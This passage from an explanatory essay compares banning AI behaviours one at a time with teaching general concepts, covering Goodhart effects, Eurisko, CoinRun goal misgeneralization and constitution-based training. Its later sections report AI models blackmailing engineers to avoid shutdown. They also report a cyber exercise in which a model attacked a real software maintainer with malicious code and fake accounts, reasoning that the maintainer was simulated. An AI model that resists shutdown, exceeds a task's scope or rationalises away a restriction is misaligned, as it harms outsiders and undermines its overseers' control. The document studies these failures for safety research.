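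Armstrong replied under Demski's post that the worst case holds only if the right objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing one key ingredient of a good life causes a steep loss in that objective, the AI will avoid the loss even when the objective has a low weight. If the zero in the example becomes −50, the lopsided plan's total falls to 1.2 and the balanced plan scores higher. The AI has to know that the losses are steep, and Armstrong said that anyone hoping to defeat Goodhart's law would need to include this kind of information.

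Armstrong agreed that the correct objective must be among the hypotheses. In his own research, he planned to guarantee this by defining people's preferences as whatever a specified process constructs from observations of them. This definition meets the mathematical requirement, but there is still a risk of choosing the wrong process.

Demski agreed that more assumptions were needed but wasn't sure he wanted to make them about resources. He suggested that hypotheses learned from the same data might agree enough to make it hard to violate one while satisfying the rest, though he doubted this was sufficient. He also mentioned in the discussion that an AI could maximise a weighted product of the scores instead of a sum. A zero on any objective then makes the product zero, so the lopsided plan loses. He expected this rule to have its own problems.

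In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) had by December worked out what the argument requires. His example is a robot that puts 50.1% probability on a reward for standing on the left and 49.9% on a reward for standing on the right, so it goes left and stays there for ever. He argued that if the rewards really are linear, even a supporter of the right-hand reward should accept that policy before learning which reward is more probable, because walking back and forth wastes turns. If each further turn in the same place is worth slightly less, the robot keeps returning to both sides. He thought people fear the robot staying on one side for ever because they know that their values have diminishing returns and that the objectives in such examples leave this out.

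He concluded that people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if the AI uses a weighted mixture of candidate objectives, puts them on a common scale and allows for diminishing returns, and if the candidates include an ideal objective whose probability is not unfairly low. He thought this last condition was the hardest to ensure. Learning systems tend to favour simple hypotheses, and an objective that covers everything people care about is unlikely to be simple. Here he concedes a good deal to Demski. The gridworld works because its designer knows in advance that the answer is a number between zero and one.

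### Uncertainty and fuzziness

In his exchange with Dai, Armstrong decided that "uncertainty" was partly the wrong word. Suppose the robot is uncertain whether a shape under a dust sheet is a vase. Lifting the sheet may settle the question. But if the object turns out to be a tall bowl with a narrow neck, the robot could know everything about it and about its owner's brain and still have no answer, because the owner's idea of a vase has no exact boundary. Armstrong called this second condition fuzziness.

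The distinction was Armstrong's answer to one of Dai's worries. Dai had pointed to work by Jessica Taylor, who examined several ways to formalise people's uncertainty about their own utility functions and concluded that none would make an AI corrigible. Armstrong replied that he didn't assume people have a utility function for the AI to discover. The AI has to draw boundaries that people can't know, as image classifiers already do between cats and dogs. More evidence therefore won't remove all of the AI's caution, which also means that Dai's objection about cost still applies.

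When the concept is fuzzy, the robot can still learn more from further bans about what its owner already thinks, but it can't learn an opinion the owner doesn't have. Somebody must decide how the robot should extend the concept, even if only by choosing its training method.

### From patches to concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work is about such extensions. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the definition of death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing their patients' deaths. This is an example of model splintering, in which features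 that used to occur together no longer do, and a concept built on them stops working. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. The primer applies the idea to Goodhart's law and to agents that learn the wrong goal, as in the video game CoinRun.

The cleaning robot's bans splinter when it can hide a breakage. The owner noticed every earlier breakage, so the bans fit both "don't break things" and "don't let the owner see broken things", and the robot can now obey the second without obeying the first. The idea of splintering adds to the 2017 proposal a way for the AI to recognise that its patches have several things in common and that it now matters which of these it follows.

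Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) describes how an AI might detect this. People click on a button to report whether they were happy with an interaction, and in the training data the happy ones also smile. The AI can't tell whether it should pursue clicks or smiles, but this is harmless while they go together. Later it meets smiling people who leave before answering and bored people who click at random. It can then compare how well it would score on each objective by pursuing only that one with how well it would score by pursuing a mixture. Suppose it could score 10 on either objective alone, but the best compromise averages 7. The gap is then 3. A large gap means the objectives conflict and the reward has splintered.

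The AI can ask people, or it can act conservatively so that it does acceptably on all the candidate objectives. Asking fails once the AI can predict how each question will shape the answer, because choosing the question then amounts to choosing its own objective. Armstrong suggested training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but expected that people would eventually have nothing left to teach a sufficiently powerful AI.

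In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong described asking a human as a stopgap for current systems. He thought it was harder to generate the right extrapolation as a candidate than to choose it from the candidates. In his view, most of the problem is already solved if an AI is unsure whether to make videos of happy people or make actual people happy, because many systems produce only one candidate.

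Unlabelled observations can help produce the candidates. Armstrong described images in which one digit sits above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". The label could depend on the top digit, the bottom digit or any of hundreds of curves within them. If the AI then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ and that this distinction needs attention. Seeing worthless vases and expensive laptops around the house could alert the cleaning robot to a similar distinction before it had broken any of them.

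Filan challenged the conservative option because one candidate might be the exact reverse of another in some new situation, and then no plan would satisfy both. Armstrong agreed that combining objectives doesn't really work when they are strictly opposed, and called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". He would give little weight to a value that suddenly reverses for no apparent reason, just as people ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse tomorrow.

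Some cases are unlike anything people have firm opinions about. In Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*, an AI chief executive makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans them and the company closes, but the shareholders gain status from owning the only ones, as the AI planned. Armstrong wasn't sure whether he would approve and wanted to know more about whether the teddies could suffer. A list of bans written beforehand would be unlikely to settle the matter, because whoever wrote it would never have considered such a case. He argued that a powerful AI will constantly face choices of this kind and must learn to extend moral values roughly as people do. He told AXRP that no theory shows this to be either possible or impossible, and that its difficulty was more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

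## Evidence from experiments and systems in use

Experiments and real systems give evidence on whether an AI moves to a close substitute when people ban a behaviour, and whether examples can teach it the intended concept. A wargame from the early 1980s is the clearest case of substitution. Most later work is about learning from examples.

### Rule changes in a wargame

Eurisko was a program that searched for new ideas by following rules of thumb, some of which it had written itself. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, its creator, the Stanford computer scientist Lenat (1983), described using it to design fleets for an annual tournament. The tournament had many published rules, and a simulator decided the battles. Designers could calculate from the rules how thickening a ship's armour would affect its price, weight and agility. Eurisko simulated a battle, analysed the result, adjusted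 the fleets and fought again, a process that the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares to natural selection.

One of the program's rules of thumb was to take any operation that combines two things of the same kind and try it with one thing in both places:

g(a) = f(a, a)

Applied to addition, this gives doubling, and to multiplication, squaring. In fleet design, it led to the idea of having one ship do two jobs. Every fleet had to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders, which normally stayed out of the fighting. Lenat's fleet used warships as tenders. Whenever a front-line ship suffered moderate damage, it traded places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had only ever done it in desperation, near the end of a battle close to stalemate.

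The tournament directors disliked the tactic and changed the rules for 1982 so that ships could no longer trade places instantly. According to Lenat, the changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

The new tactic achieved nearly the same result as the old one, since trading places and sinking both get a damaged ship out of the line. Unlike the penalties in Yudkowsky's heroin story, the rule changes themselves created the new loopholes, according to Lenat. In the earlier notation, a patch of this kind can raise U(N), the score of a neighbouring behaviour, as well as lowering U(B).

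The 1982 rules also banned a tiny, unarmed ship from the 1981 fleet that was too agile to hit. An important ship in the next fleet was its opposite, with massive weapons and no defence, although both designs came from a rule of thumb about trying extreme values. Their difference fits Armstrong's caution that the replacement will often, but not always, resemble what people banned. Lenat named no substitute for a third banned design, a fighter with just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier.

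The simulator defined victory exactly. The directors wanted more than a legal winner, perhaps battles between fleets that made sense, but they had not managed to write that down.

These few anecdotes come from the program's developer, there was no comparison fleet, and people did part of the work. Lenat wrote that the rule of thumb "caused us to consider" using warships as tenders. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* reported that Lenat credited himself with 60% of the solution and Eurisko with 40%, and suspected that even this overstated the program's share. The tournament is therefore good evidence that patched rules leave loopholes that a thorough search can find, but weaker evidence about what a program would do alone.

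### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes experiments in which the agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level but often missed the coin.

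Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, just as several rules about vases fitted the same bans. The researchers trained further agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The agents made the mistake less often as the share of those levels rose.

The variation need not cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level. At test time, the agent could find coins anywhere. This is encouraging for Armstrong's proposal, because the examples covered only a fifth of the range that mattered. But the researchers already knew they had to vary the coin's position, while the owner of a cleaning robot may never think to vary whether anyone sees the breakage.

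Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent without moving the coin in the training levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), they trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin on the right. Their own agent, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), had the same kind of training levels but then kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. The algorithm compared the new scenes with the rewarded and unrewarded ones it already had, and worked with two candidate rewards. One bit of extra information determined which one to pursue. In a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

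A "prudent" version did not use the extra bit and maximised the average of the two candidates. If reaching the coin scores 1 on one candidate and reaching the wall scores 1 on the other, visiting both averages 1 and visiting only one averages ½. The prudent agent therefore has a reason to visit both wherever the level allows it. Armstrong discussed this conservative combination with Filan.

One bit of human input was enough only because there were two candidates. Choosing among k candidates takes at least log₂ k yes-or-no answers, which is still only five for the 32 combinations in the vase example. Getting the right candidate on the list at all is harder, as Armstrong told AXRP, though a game with one coin and one wall makes it easy. None of these experiments involved bans, so they don't show whether an agent that has learned the right concept from bans would stop looking for substitutes.

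### Principles and reasons

The CoinRun agent had to learn what a coin was from the game, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about harm, honesty and consent before anyone trains it to behave well. Like the toxicologist, it may therefore need only a few examples. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested how much this prior knowledge can help. It used a method in which an AI model gives the feedback that people would otherwise give, guided only by a list of written principles called a constitution. The paper compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity.

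The largest dialogue models generalised from the single principle, becoming harmless assistants that expressed no interest in motives such as power, although the principle didn't mention power. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback. Detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm, and Kundu and colleagues concluded that both general and detailed principles have value.

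The experiment supports Armstrong's hope that a system can infer restrictions nobody listed. It doesn't test his method, because the researchers gave the model the general concept instead of having it infer the concept from a set of bans. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains that the model also fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to see before people use the system.

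Designers can also supply the reason behind each example. Lenat's 1983 paper describes an imagined program for cleaning up chemical spills, whose rules prescribe lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out, the program might replace it with lye, which also neutralises acid. Lye works for acetic and hydrochloric acid but not for sulphuric acid, where lime is also meant to form an insoluble compound that settles out, because lye forms a soluble one. The three rules look alike without their justifications, so the program needs those to determine where the substitution is safe.

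Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, applied a similar idea to Claude. Their starting point was an earlier study in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives these figures for one test of blackmail:

| Training | Blackmail rate |
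|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 22% |
| Good responses without ethical deliberation | 15% |
| The same responses with ethical deliberation | 3% |

Demonstrations alone lowered the rate by 7 percentage points, and demonstrations with reasons lowered it by 19. Demonstrations without reasons resemble a list of patches because they show the model what to do in each case and leave it to infer the reason.

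The researchers also examined how closely the training had to resemble the test. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. By Clauday's account, three million tokens (word fragments) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. In the test, the AI itself had to decide what to do, so something it learned from advising other people carried over to its own conduct. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail altogether on this evaluation, whereas the earlier Opus 4 resorted to it up to 96% of the time.

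A perfect score on a blackmail test covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four other failures in leading models that acted as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These failures arose in different scenarios, so they do not show that models substitute other misbehaviour for blackmail. To show substitution, researchers would need to remove one option from a scenario and observe which one the model chose next.

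OpenAI has also moved towards general values. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a reason close to Armstrong's, that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the company dropped most of its style rules. It kept most other rules as defaults that users and developers can change, and set firm limits only where people need protection.

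The revision shows what one developer expects to work. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and it is testing new ways to teach them the values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For instance, if a request is illegal, cruel and contrary to what the user wants, almost any value is a reason to refuse it, so the example can't show which value should prevail when they conflict. Armstrong's fifth ban on a vase likewise doesn't teach an AI what to do in difficult cases.

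### Stating a concept and acting on it

Kundu and colleagues relied partly on what their models said about themselves. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour learned in training may not survive when the model runs in a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The article reports no experiment, but an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has since provided evidence.

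In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

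During the incident, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. In long tasks, software periodically summarises the model's earlier work, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and applied up to 16 edits. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

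After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every sample with all 16 edits. Five of the other six models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that this would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

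A model that can identify an attack as harmful has some version of the intended concept, at least when a question calls for it, but the concept may not come up during the task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs where models attacked included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 could name the relevant restriction but did not apply it to the choice it was making.

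An explicit ban did more to prevent attacks than the 16 pieces of information. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples, or 12%. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 30%, but it is well below the rate without the ban. This is a point in favour of specific patches, at least for the behaviour they name. The attack count doesn't show whether the model found some other objectionable method in the remaining 22 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues also noted that such limits would usually come from a developer's or user's instructions, whereas this ban was in the model's summary of its own work.

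Something like substitution did occur without a ban. In some runs, a model considered the harm of attacking one target, stopped planning that attack, and later attacked the project's maintainer. The exercise also began with a summary of failed attempts, which gave the model a reason to look for another approach.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor evidence that nobody real was involved. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. In Bayesian terms,

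new odds = old odds × (probability of the file if the maintainer is an AI ÷ probability of the file if the maintainer is human)

If the file is about equally likely in both cases, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues called this a form of motivated reasoning and suspected it arose because training had favoured completing tasks, though their evidence for this was indirect.

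An AI can get around a restriction this way even when the restriction is broad enough to cover the case. Mythos 5 kept the forbidden action, rather than switching to one the ban did not cover, and reached a false belief about the facts under which the ban would not apply. A more general rule against harming real people would not prevent this, because the AI would apply the rule only if it accepted that the people were real.

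The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each exercise named a permitted target, and they measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
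| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, so it might attack if those obstacles were gone. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Delivering the code was still outside its instructions, even if the results were fabricated.

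Anthropic's newer models had low rates, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. A model that had learned "don't attack outsiders" would behave the same as one that had learned "don't attack outsiders during an alignment test" in every exercise that both recognised as a test.
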